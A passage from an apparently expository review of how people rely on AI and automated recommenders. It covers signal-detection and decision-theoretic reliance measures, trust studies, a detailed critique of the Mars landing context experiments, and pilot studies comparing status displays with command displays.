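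Suppose a commander accepts 90% of an AI's right verdicts and 50% of its wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.28 and a response bias (c) of −0.64. With a new display, the commander accepts only 22% of wrong verdicts, but also only 69% of right ones. The designer reports that overreliance has more than halved. However, d′ is still about 1.28 while c has risen to 0.14, so the commander has become more sceptical but no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

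Whether the scepticism helps depends on how accurate the computer is. If the computer is right in 90 landings out of 100, scepticism lowers the commander's correct decisions from 86 to about 70. If the computer is right in only 50, scepticism raises them from 70 to about 74. *Beyond AI advice* makes a similar point, that a neutral bias works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and a tendency to accept works better when the AI is more accurate.

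The second operator in the ten-case example, who accepted half the right answers and three-quarters of the wrong ones, has a d′ of −0.67. A negative value means the person accepts bad advice more readily than good. The first operator's d′ is not finite, because Z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses an alternative, A′, which remains finite at those rates and runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination.

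### The decision-theoretic account

Signal detection separates two kinds of error but does not measure how much each one reduces performance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) try to measure this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, leads to contradictions. In several experiments, people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little. Yet most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition counts as relying on the AI too much.

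Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the AI's answer differs from their own:

γ = Pr(final decision = recommendation | recommendation ≠ person's own answer)

The appropriate level of reliance is how often a rational decision-maker would follow the AI if they chose the answer with the higher expected payoff in each case, given the available information. Overreliance means following the AI more often than that across a set of cases, so following one recommendation that looked sound at the time but was wrong does not prove overreliance.

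Suppose the commander and the mission computer disagree about 40 landings. The sky is clear in 20 of them, and the computer has a 90% chance of being right in each. There is dust in the other 20, and the computer has a 30% chance of being right in each. The only options are "execute" and "abort", so the commander is right whenever the computer is wrong.

- Always siding with the computer gives 24 correct decisions on average, and always siding with the commander gives 16. The better of the two, 24, is the baseline.
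- Siding with the computer under clear skies and with the commander in dust gives 32, the benchmark. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 50%.
- The actual commander sides with the computer in 15 clear landings and 15 dusty ones, a reliance level of 75%, and gets 22 right.
- Someone who also sided with it 30 times, but chose the best 30, would get 28 right.

The commander falls ten decisions short of the benchmark. Four of the ten are lost by relying on the computer too often (32 minus 28), and six by relying on it in the wrong landings (28 minus 22). Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is 8 here, to get 0.5 and 0.75.

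Accepting fewer verdicts would not alone recover the four. A commander who accepted the computer's verdict in ten clear landings and ten dusty ones would have the appropriate reliance level but get only 20 right. Context could help much more, because it can show the commander which landings are dusty.

### When nobody records an initial judgement

The reliance level, the switching rate, weight of advice and both relative measures compare the final decision with an answer the person reached alone. When the recommendation comes first, there is no record of such an answer. A commander who sees "execute" and executes may have followed the computer or reached the same conclusion from the charts.

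Most studies of appropriate reliance ask participants to answer before they see the advice, which limits what researchers know about recommendation-first systems. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants answer, see the advice and then revise, while four used a single step, some of them alongside the two-step version. Twenty of the 22 also relied on novices. The review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these figures describe the studies that took the most care over appropriate reliance. The field's most informative measures therefore come mainly from novices who answered first, and doing so may change how they treat the recommendation.

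Researchers can still measure the effect of a wrong recommendation by comparing groups. Suppose they randomly assign people to decide without a recommender, to see the recommendation first, or to make their own judgement first, and give everyone the same case, in which the recommendation is wrong. If 80% of the unaided group answer correctly, compared with 55% of the recommendation-first group and 70% of the judgement-first group, the wrong recommendation lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points in the recommendation-first group and 10 in the judgement-first group. These are net effects, so researchers cannot tell which individuals changed their minds. They can also compare how often people agree with the recommender, how accurate people are when it is right and when it is wrong, and how well they distinguish good advice from bad, because these measures need only the final decisions.

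Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared five groups, with 290 participants in total. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these received only the recommendation, another also received an explanation, and the third also had a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

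Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three groups with recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than the group without AI did, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34. Measuring accuracy alone would not have shown this change in the mix of errors. The group that explored evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the group without AI.

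In this experiment a hit meant finding a theme that was present, whatever the AI had recommended, so the results do not show how well participants told good advice from bad. The unaided group's estimated criterion was 1.16, well on the cautious side of neutral, so the recommendations moved people towards neutral. Benk and Miller describe this shift as a hidden bias, but whether it is harmful depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

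### Trust questionnaires and what people do

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they agree with statements about a system, such as that it is reliable or deceptive. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that McGrath and colleagues tested the widely used 12-item Trust in Automation Scale with current AI applications and developed a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short version predicted people's intention to rely on the system. This intention was also self-reported, and several recent studies have found that people's behaviour can differ from what they report.

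*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment in which 128 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about. The students were not told which answers were correct.

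In the final discussion, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 90% of students, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 88%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%. Students then rated how often their assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, and the three groups averaged 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0. Students had noticed a problem with the two less accurate assistants but followed them about as often as the accurate one.

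The rating was about errors, not trust itself. When students rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant in real life, the averages were 4.5, 3.9 and 3.9, and the differences were not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have had too weak a sense of the assistant's unreliability to act on it, or that their ratings reflected how far they had already gone along with it. In a companion experiment that revealed the correct answer after each discussion, ratings and reliance both varied with how accurate the assistant had been, so the two do not always diverge.

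Other studies also find a loose connection between stated trust and reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants took a position on experts' advice and could change it after talking to an AI. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted a shift away from the experts, and only modestly (a standardised coefficient of 0.21). In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they used AI heavily but distrusted it, and seldom consulted the human experts they trusted. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and found that when stated trust fell, reliance did not consistently fall to the same extent. However, only one of the six deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next.

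Whether reported trust predicts reliance may depend on the kind of trust researchers ask about. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, people's general propensity to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI assistance. Its hypothesis was instead that the trust people report after one problem correlates with their switching rate on the next.

The result can also depend on how researchers group participants. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, found a correlation of 0.43 between trust and agreement with the AI across all participants. But the correlation was negative within each explanation condition, at −0.35 in two conditions and a non-significant −0.17 in the third. This pattern can arise when conditions with higher average trust also have higher average agreement, even though the more trusting people within each condition agree less. A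 designer who saw only the overall figure could wrongly conclude that people who report more trust follow the system more often.

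## Showing the situation first: the Mars landing experiments

The Mars landing task comes from a series of experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology on whether people supervise a recommender better if they first see the facts behind its recommendation. In the main study, by Srivastava and colleagues, the mission computer was always right in the first phase and wrong in four landings out of ten in the second. People who saw the satellites, weather and entry angle agreed with fewer of the wrong recommendations. The researchers describe their technique as structuring the order in which people see context and the recommendation, but they compared people who had context with people who had none, so the results don't show whether the order matters.

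### One landing, step by step

In the fullest version of the experiment, one landing went as follows.

1. Three screens show the positions of the navigation satellites, the locations of the dust storms, and the angle at which the probe has to enter the atmosphere.
2. The participant answers a multiple-choice question about each screen, such as which satellite is closest to Mars.
3. The participant judges whether the conditions are risky or safe enough to attempt a landing. The computer then reveals its own reading of the conditions.
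4. The computer proposes a trajectory, and six charts describe it: velocity against altitude, heating rate, heat load, acceleration, the path over the ground, and confidence in the landing. Shading marks the safe, risky and dangerous ranges. The participant labels each chart "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe".
5. The participant decides whether to execute or abort the landing.
6. The computer reveals its recommendation, and the participant makes the final decision.

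The decision in step 5 is the initial judgement. Participants without context started at step 4, and nobody had a time limit. Participants with context also saw the computer's reading of the conditions in step 3, which was right in every landing of both phases. Only the computer's recommendation in step 6 could be wrong.

### Participants, groups and the scripted computer

Each phase had 90 participants, all adults in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. They needed no relevant experience. They watched training videos and completed six practice landings. Those who met a pass mark went on to ten scored landings.

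The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups that combined three levels of context with two ways of using the trajectory charts. Some people saw no context, some only viewed the three screens, and some also answered the questions in step 2. At each level, half only looked at the charts and half also had to label them. The first phase had 15 people per group and 30 at each level of context, according to the slides for a talk on it, *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2022).

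Srivastava and colleagues presented the computer as intelligent but fixed all its answers in advance. In the second phase, its recommendations failed under particular weather conditions, which participants did not know about. This was meant to imitate a model that works well on cases like its training data and fails on noisy or unfamiliar ones. The researchers chose 60% accuracy because it is below 70%, the level at which they expected poor automation to start affecting people. Each participant saw six right recommendations and four wrong ones.

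The pass mark may have made the groups less comparable. According to Srivastava and Feigh's slides, people had to get two of the last three practice landings right and correctly answer five of six questions about the state of the world. People in the no-context groups never saw the screens showing that information. Unless they took some other test, they had an easier pass mark, and the context groups may have lost more of their careless participants before scoring began. How much this matters depends on how many people failed.

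A later paper on the same platform, *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), gives a different pass mark, five correct practice landings out of six. It also reports that participants learned whether their practice decisions were right but got no feedback during the scored landings. If the earlier phases followed the same procedure, participants could discover that the computer was unreliable only by comparing its recommendations with their own reading of the evidence.

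### When the computer was always right

In the first phase, people made the same initial decision as the computer in 60% to 85% of landings without context and 80% to 95% with it. Because the computer was always right, these figures are also the accuracy of people's initial decisions. Context therefore helped people judge the trajectory before they received any recommendation.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this with an analysis of variance, which produces an F value by comparing the differences between groups with the differences among people in the same group. Context had a significant effect on initial agreement (F(2,82) = 10.425, p = 0.0001). The p-value is the probability of an F value at least this large if context made no difference. Labelling the charts had no significant effect (p = 0.0891).

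The difference disappeared after people saw the recommendation, because a correct recommendation made up for the missing facts. Average final agreement was about 90% in every group, and context had no detectable effect on it (F(2,82) = 0.076, p = 0.9265), although scores varied less among people who had context. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022), which first reported this phase, concludes that final team performance did not significantly improve. The paper also says in its discussion section that context improved team performance, but this is true only of the initial judgement.

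The researchers also counted how often people changed their initial decision to match the computer's. Context had a large effect (F(2,82) = 18.95, p < 0.0001), and people without it switched more often. In the conference paper, Srivastava and colleagues call this a tendency to over-rely on the computer. However, the computer made no errors in this phase, so everyone who switched to its answer was correcting a mistake. In the later report, they accept that agreeing with the computer may have been good behaviour here, but they still cite the result as evidence that context protects against overreliance.

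The same figures may even show a drawback of context, because people who had studied the situation seem to have kept a larger share of their initial mistakes when shown the right answer. At the midpoints of the two ranges, people without context would start out wrong in 27.5% of landings and end up wrong in about 10%, correcting nearly two-thirds of their mistakes. People with context would start out wrong in 12.5% and also end up wrong in about 10%, correcting only a fifth. The midpoints are not group averages, so the exact shares mean little, but the direction fits the large difference in switching.

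That would be underreliance, similar to how judges discount advice once they have their own reasons. The mistakes that remained after participants saw the context may also have been the harder ones, for which a bare "execute" or "abort" was less convincing.

### When the computer was wrong in four landings out of ten

The table compares the two phases. Each F value tests the effect of context and has 2 and 82 degrees of freedom.

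| | First phase: computer always right | Second phase: computer right in 60% of landings |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agreement without context | 60–85% | 60–75% |
| Initial agreement with context | 80–95% | 55–70% |
| Effect on initial agreement | F = 10.425, p = 0.0001 | F = 1.577, p = 0.2127 |
| Effect on final agreement, all landings | F = 0.076, p = 0.9265 | F = 2.597, p = 0.0806 |
| Effect on final agreement when the computer was wrong | No such landings | F = 8.115, p = 0.0006 |

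Srivastava and colleagues treat 60% agreement as ideal in the second phase, although a participant can also reach 60% by accepting as many wrong recommendations as they reject right ones. Context brought initial agreement slightly, but not significantly, closer to 60%.

Context may still have helped people's initial judgements, even though it had no effect on initial agreement. Suppose the computer is right in 60% of landings, and someone is right in 72.5%, whether or not the computer is. They will match its recommendation in 54.5% of landings, which is 60% of 72.5 (both right) plus 40% of 27.5 (both wrong). Someone who is right in 87.5% will match it in 57.5%. A gain of 15 points in accuracy changes agreement by only 3 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

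Final agreement across all ten landings has the same weakness, because good judgement raises agreement with right recommendations and lowers it with wrong ones. A hypothetical person who accepts 90% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones agrees with the computer 78% of the time and is right in 70% of landings. If context changes those rates to 95% and 45%, overall agreement falls to 75% while accuracy rises to 79%.

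The strongest evidence in the series that context helps people catch a recommender's errors comes from the landings where the computer was wrong. In those landings, final agreement with the computer fell towards 40% as people had more context, a significant effect (F(2,82) = 8.115, p = 0.0006). Agreement with correct recommendations rose towards 100%, but Srivastava and colleagues give no separate test for this. They tested the wrong recommendations separately after finding no significant overall effect. However, this is the obvious comparison in a study of overreliance, and its p-value would stay below 0.05 after a correction for dozens of tests.

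Srivastava and colleagues write that context reduced people's bias towards agreement but did not eliminate it. Participants who saw context still ended up agreeing with the computer on 40% of its errors, or between one and two of the four on average.

People may have agreed with fewer wrong recommendations because they made fewer of the computer's mistakes on their own, so the lower rate does not show that they became better at resisting wrong recommendations. Because 60% of the recommendations were right, any initial agreement above 60% must include wrong answers that people reached before seeing the computer's.

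The midpoint of the range reported for people without context is 67.5%. If they matched 80% of the right recommendations, they must also have matched about half of the wrong ones.

The probe is safer if people end up agreeing with fewer wrong recommendations, whether context improves their initial judgement, their resistance to bad recommendations, or both. But a designer would want to know which. Relative self-reliance would separate the two effects because it counts only the cases where the person was initially right and the computer wrong. The experiment recorded the initial judgements this measure requires.

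### Workload and trust

Participants rated their workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire whose items include mental demand, effort and frustration. In the first phase, people shown context reported more effort but less frustration, and rated their own performance higher. In the second phase, they again reported more mental demand (F = 6.54) and effort (F = 3.57). If these tests had the same degrees of freedom as the others, the p-values would be about 0.002 and 0.03.

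Context had no significant effect on frustration or self-rated performance in the second phase. Srivastava and colleagues write in their discussion that context raised people's confidence in both phases, but their results support this only for the first phase, in which the computer was always right.

Labelling the charts also made the task more demanding and frustrating, and it had no significant effect on agreement in either phase. Srivastava and Feigh claim in their slides that performance improved when people answered questions about the context or labelled the charts, but was weaker when they did both. The combined effect was not significant in the first phase (F(2,82) = 0.650, p = 0.5248), so designers have little reason to rely on that claim.

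Participants answered a trust questionnaire on a scale from −3 to +3. Before the task, they rated their faith in people and in technology, and these ratings did not predict any of their decisions. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the computer's capabilities. Context did not significantly affect this trust in either phase (p = 0.4764 in the second).

The abstract of the same report nevertheless states that showing context "accurately calibrated the human operator's trust in the recommender". The abstract of the journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, also lists calibrated trust as a finding. If context calibrated trust, the difference in trust between the reliable computer and the unreliable one should have been larger among people who had context. The closest result is a slight fall in trust with more context in the second phase, which was compatible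 with chance. In their discussion, Srivastava and colleagues state that the computer's reliability affected trust but context did not.

Context may have changed people's trust in ways that the questionnaire could not detect. A commander might trust the computer in clear weather and distrust it in dust, then give a middling rating when asked for only one at the end. People agreed with wrong recommendations less often, which fits that account, but this shows a change in reliance, which can happen without a change in trust. Srivastava and colleagues also suggest that ten landings may have been too few for trust to develop.

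### Having context, or having it first

Everyone in both phases made an initial decision before seeing the computer's recommendation, and nobody saw the context after it. Three more groups would be needed to find out what produced the benefit:

- One would see the recommendation first and the context afterwards, and then make a final decision. Comparing it with a group that saw the context first, also without an initial decision, would test order.
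- Another would see the context and then the recommendation, again with a single decision at the end. Comparing it with the existing context groups would test the effect of committing to an initial decision.
- A third would follow the existing procedure but never learn the computer's reading of the conditions.

The last of these matters because in step 3 people with context also received the computer's assessment of whether the conditions were risky or safe, which was always correct. A participant who misread the storm map got the correct reading a moment later, before looking at the trajectory.

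In the second phase, this could also have exposed the computer's errors. If the computer first described the conditions as risky and then recommended "execute", the description and the recommendation would have seemed to conflict. People without context saw only the recommendation, so they could not notice the conflict. How often such conflicts occurred depends on which landings the researchers chose, but the recommendation failed in particular weather conditions, so they may have been common among the errors.

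Real recommenders seldom come with an infallible summary of the situation. If part of the benefit came from that summary, a display with only the raw facts would help less than the experiment suggests. People with context also made an extra judgement in every landing, so they may simply have paid closer attention.

Srivastava and colleagues did not measure situation awareness directly in all the groups, and they acknowledge that they had no way to measure it in people who neither saw the context nor labelled the charts. Their variable "World State Awareness" describes only how much context people saw, not what they understood. They infer that because high-performing teams share a picture of the situation and performance rose with context, a better shared picture must explain the rise. But the improvement could also have come from the computer's reading of the conditions or from closer attention.

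The measurements are also not enough to support the claim that people discovered the computer's error boundary. A commander who sees a storm above the landing site can reject a recommendation to land without having any idea when the computer fails. To test whether people had learned the boundary, the researchers could have asked them to name the conditions in which the computer went wrong, or to predict before each recommendation whether it would be right. Judging the weather and knowing the boundary both help a commander catch errors, but only a commander who knows the boundary can tell from the weather that the computer is likely to be wrong.

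Srivastava and colleagues designed the computer's errors so that novices could detect them, and the context included the weather information that distinguished the failures. Their results therefore do not show how well people would do when a recommender fails for reasons that do not appear on any display. In that case, the context might look reassuring even though the recommendation is wrong.

The researchers also describe all the errors as "risky", which suggests that the computer recommended landing when it should have recommended aborting. If so, people who had just looked at dust storms might have caught more errors because they were more inclined to abort, without being any better at telling good recommendations from bad. Agreement with correct recommendations also rose, but this is only partial evidence against that explanation, because some of those recommendations may have been to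 abort. Separate results for "execute" and "abort" recommendations would show whether the explanation is right.

Finally, the participants were novices doing a simple task with no time limit. Ockerman's *Supporting mixed-initiative emergency flight planning by portraying procedure context information* describes a harder task, one too difficult for pilots to do well in the time available and too open-ended for automation to do perfectly in every situation. Testing whether context helps in those conditions calls for trained operators, such as the 32 professional pilots whom Zhang and colleagues studied.

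### Context compared with a one-sentence explanation

Many developers try to help people check a recommender by explaining its output. Srivastava and Feigh compared this approach with showing context, using data from 180 participants who all worked with the computer that was right 60% of the time. One group had neither aid, one had context, one had an explanation, and one had both. The data for the first two groups came from the earlier experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between the old groups and the new ones. Differences in who took part, and when, could have affected the comparison.

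The explanation was a single sentence that appeared with the recommendation and named two or three of the trajectory charts. One example cited risky heating and particularly bad figures for acceleration and landing. When the recommendation was wrong, the explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation, so participants who looked at them could see that the reasons did not fit. This made the test favourable to explanations, because a real system's explanations may make a wrong answer sound plausible.

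Participants given neither context nor an explanation made the right final decision in about 70% of landings, compared with an average of about 80% in the groups given one or both. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right in 60%. The four groups differed significantly (F(3,172) = 8.787, p < 0.0001), and each aided group did better than the unaided one. The three aided groups, including the one with both aids, did not differ significantly from one another.

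Srivastava and Feigh found no significant difference in performance between context and explanations, and they describe the two as equivalent. But the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either. To support a claim of equivalence, they would have needed to decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant and then show that the true difference was probably smaller than that.

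Overall final agreement did not differ significantly between the four groups (F(3,172) = 2.024, p = 0.1123), which is unsurprising because that measure responds little to better judgement. Accuracy did differ between people who labelled the charts and people who only looked at them (p = 0.0137), although according to the text, only the type of aid had a significant effect.

People with only an explanation changed their initial decision to match the computer's slightly more often than people with context did. Srivastava and Feigh interpret this as greater reliance on the computer and conclude that context is better at reducing overreliance. The evidence for that conclusion is thin. They report the difference in switching between the four groups as F(3,172) = 3.469 with p < 0.0001, but those figures give a p-value of about 0.02. That is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is much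 weaker evidence than a p-value below 0.0001 would be. The result also shows only that the four groups were not all alike, not that the explanation and context groups differed from each other.

More switching is not necessarily worse, either. The explanation arrived with the recommendation, so people given only an explanation made their initial decision without any aid, like the unaided group. If the two groups began equally accurate, the explanation group must have reached 80% by responding better to what it saw afterwards. So some of the switching that looks like deference was probably people correcting their mistakes. People given context had received their help before the initial decision and had fewer mistakes left to correct. A fair comparison of overreliance would count only switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

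According to the abstract, people with context were also better at identifying the conditions in which the computer erred, but none of the listed measures (agreement, accuracy, switching, completion time, trust and workload) required them to identify those conditions. Trust was again similar across the groups and mildly positive, at around +1 on the scale from −3 to +3, even though the computer gave the wrong recommendation in four landings out of ten.

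Both aids made the task slower and more mentally demanding than with neither, though most of the extra time came from labelling the charts. The reported average time for a landing without either aid is roughly three seconds. That seems too short to read six charts and make two decisions, so either the unit is wrong or many participants were barely looking at the evidence. If they were barely looking, anything that slowed them down might have improved their decisions, whatever information it contained.

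### Abstract and detailed versions of the context

Srivastava and Feigh, with J. Kolb, tested whether the benefit depended on the design of the satellite, weather and entry-angle screens by showing the context in more abstract and more detailed forms. According to Srivastava and Feigh's summary, task performance, shared situation awareness and trust in the computer did not depend on the level of abstraction. They conclude that context helps even when it is abstract or overwhelmingly detailed.

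That conclusion would let designers use whatever display they already have. It is surprising, because people usually find a simple warning easier to act on than a screen full of readings. The procedure may explain the result. If this experiment also told participants the computer's correct reading of the conditions after they had seen the screens, they all ended up with the same accurate summary, whichever display they saw. The form of the context would then matter little here, but it could matter a great deal in a system that leaves people to interpret the screens themselves.

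No independent team appears to have published a replication of any of these experiments. The 2023 report and the journal article describe the same study, and the conference paper covers its first phase, so the three are not separate confirmations. The comparison with explanations also reuses some of that study's data. The central finding, that people shown context agree with fewer wrong recommendations, comes from the 90 participants in the second phase, who each saw four wrong recommendations.

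## Information about the situation or a recommended action: studies of pilots and operators

Since at least 1990, researchers studying cockpits and control rooms have asked whether a computer should give operators information about the situation or recommend an action. Most of their experiments used professional pilots, while the Mars task used novices. In some of these experiments the information about the situation could also be wrong, whereas in the Mars task it was always correct.

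### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages that a designer can automate. On an aircraft flying through icy cloud, they might look like this:

1. Information acquisition: sensors measure the airspeed and detect ice.
2. Information analysis: the system concludes that the ice is on the tailplane, the small wing at the back.
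3. Decision selection: the system recommends a response, such as raising the flaps.
4. Action implementation: the system raises the flaps.

Designers can also choose how far to automate each stage. At the third stage, a system might list every possible response, recommend one, or act on its own choice unless the pilot objects.

Much of the research concerns the boundary between the second and third stages. A status display stops after the second stage and shows the pilot where the ice is, while a command display continues to the third and shows what to do about it, so it is a simple recommender.

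A status display provides context that a system has already interpreted. The Mars computer in effect provided a status display when it classified the conditions as risky or safe.

A wrong status display should do less harm than a wrong command. A pilot who reads "ice on the tailplane" still has to work out how to respond, and may notice in the process that the aircraft's behavior doesn't match the display, while one who reads "raise the flaps" can act without considering where the ice is. But working out a response takes time, and the pilot may not have enough if the aircraft is close to stalling.

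### Right and wrong advice about ice

In *Status or Recommendation*, an early study using an aircraft identification task, Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave some participants information about an aircraft's status and others a recommendation. The two were about equally useful when they were right, but wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong status information did.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested the same distinction with pilots in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Ice on the wings or tailplane can make an aircraft stall. Pilots lower the nose to recover from a wing stall but raise it to recover from a tailplane stall, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make the stall worse.

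Pilots often have little evidence of their own about where the ice is. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey sent to 6,407 regional airline pilots, of whom 386 replied. Of those who replied, 93% said they detect ice mainly by looking for it, although they cannot see the tailplane and may see little at night.

In the experiment, 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking ice can cause. Eight approaches involved wing ice, eight involved tailplane ice and four had no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing the location of the ice, and nine had a command display showing how to respond. The aids were right 70% of the time.

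Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. The drop in performance with inaccurate information was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Bragg and colleagues, who don't separate the two displays, report that pilots stalled 30% of the time with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

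At 70% reliability, the last two rates average 39%, so pilots would have stalled less often without the aid. If the rates stayed the same, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match having no aid. This estimate is rough because the approaches with wrong information may have been harder in other ways, and pilots might trust a more reliable aid more and check it less.

Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues qualify this, suggesting command displays for problems that need an immediate response and status displays where there is more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences. The experiment was about impending stalls close to the ground, which are both urgent and dangerous to mishandle, so it is unclear which display to use under their rule.

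Showing context first may do harm when the context is wrong. Pilots did worse with an incorrect status display, which is a form of context, than with no display.

### Flight planners with and without a computer's route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, kept the available context the same and varied the recommendation. They asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms. Every pilot could look at the same maps of weather, winds and routes, and the computer calculated the fuel and time for any route they chose. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the system:

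- With the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes and never saw one from the computer.
- With the on-request version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- With the automatic version, the computer also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

The experiment compared groups that received the computer's recommended route at the start, on request, or not at all. No group had to plan its own route before seeing the computer's.

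In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. In each group with access to the computer's routes, nine of the ten pilots chose the one it suggested, which passed close to the storm. Only two pilots in the sketching group chose that route, and six stayed further north. Six pilots in the sketching group worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one in each of the other groups.

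Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to how the pilots had to work. Those who sketched had to choose each leg of the route in turn. At one waypoint they had to zoom in on the map, which showed them how close the next leg came to the forecast storm. Several then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Most of the others looked at a finished route on the national map and concluded that it was clear. Both routes were reasonable, but most of the others had not considered that the storm might move.

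In the third case, the computer made no allowance for error in the weather forecast, so the automatic version suggested an eastern route between two violent thunderstorms that could easily have merged. Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose that route, as did three in the on-request group and one in the sketching group. The difference between one pilot and four could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.3).

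The pilots' behavior before choosing is more informative than those counts. Nine of the ten in the automatic group explored more than one general direction in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group, so they weren't simply accepting what they saw. Several worked out a western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes near the end. They had no other plan in mind, so they returned to the computer's eastern route without asking how reliable the forecast around it was. One said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

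These pilots looked for more information but still accepted the bad recommendation, because they held the alternative to a stricter standard than the route already on the screen. Telling them to check more of the weather would probably not have helped, but a display that showed the same risks for both routes side by side might have.

Planning without a recommendation also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the sketching group flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north. Three of the group hadn't looked at the wind map. In the third case, one pilot who sketched his own route flew all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than the better western route. Another chose the dangerous eastern route without any suggestion from the computer, by picking the most attractive next waypoint each time and never comparing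 whole routes.

The computer was better at searching a large number of routes, while the pilots who sketched were more likely to think about how the weather might change. In the fourth case, which had only a few plausible routes, it made little difference which version of the system pilots used. The storm was isolated, and pilots in all three groups disagreed about whether saving 2% of their fuel was worth passing on the side the storm was moving towards.

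### When automation starts to choose

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a system takes on a later stage or does more within a stage. With more automation, people performed better while the system worked, and their workload tended to fall. But they had poorer situation awareness, and they performed worse when the automation failed.

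The harm was most likely when a system went from analysing information to selecting an action, which is also the difference between status displays and command displays. The meta-analysis therefore supports showing people an analysis of the situation and leaving the choice to them, if failures are likely or serious enough to outweigh the better routine performance that comes from automating the choice. It does not show that adding context to a recommendation would undo the harm, because the system would still be selecting the action.

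The categories may also fit laboratory tasks better than real work. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to comments by David Kaber, agree with him that such models may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems. They also agree that the results of automation probably depend on more than how people process information, and that researchers should study the problems that designers of real systems face. They argue about the models but give no alternative estimate of the effect.

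The boundary between information and a recommendation is hard to draw when a system's analysis of a situation leaves only one sensible action. For example, "Storm directly above the landing site" is a status message, but few commanders would land after reading it.

### Why pilots do not want to judge the system in an emergency

Many developers keep the recommendation and add explanations or confidence scores, so users can decide each time how far to trust it. Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience Through Appropriation*, discussed this approach with professional pilots. They showed the pilots two mock-ups of a tool for diversions, when a flight has to land somewhere other than its destination. One ranked the surrounding airports and recommended the best, while the other only highlighted facts the pilot should know.

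The pilots said they wouldn't trust such a tool blindly, but they rejected the idea of deliberately calibrating their trust at the moment of the decision. A pilot with a sick passenger already has to choose an airport, and a confidence score adds a second decision about whether to believe the computer.

The researchers explain the apparent contradiction through appropriation, in which people adapt a tool to their own purposes. A pilot who can steer a tool and see what it takes into account can use the helpful parts without judging the whole system. The researchers also recommend support throughout the flight, because pilots prepare for emergencies long before they happen. The study used interviews about mock-ups, so it shows what pilots wanted, not whether it would improve their decisions.

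### Diversions with recommendations, continuous support or both

Zhang and colleagues then tested the idea of continuous support with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. A tablet next to the controls listed the surrounding airports, with the weather, the runway conditions, the flying time and the fuel that would remain. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

- The version without AI showed the list only once an emergency had begun.
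- The recommendation version also appeared only in an emergency. It ranked the airports, marked up to three as recommended, and highlighted possible problems in yellow and red.
- Continuous support showed the list during normal flight as well and highlighted possible problems, but never recommended an airport.
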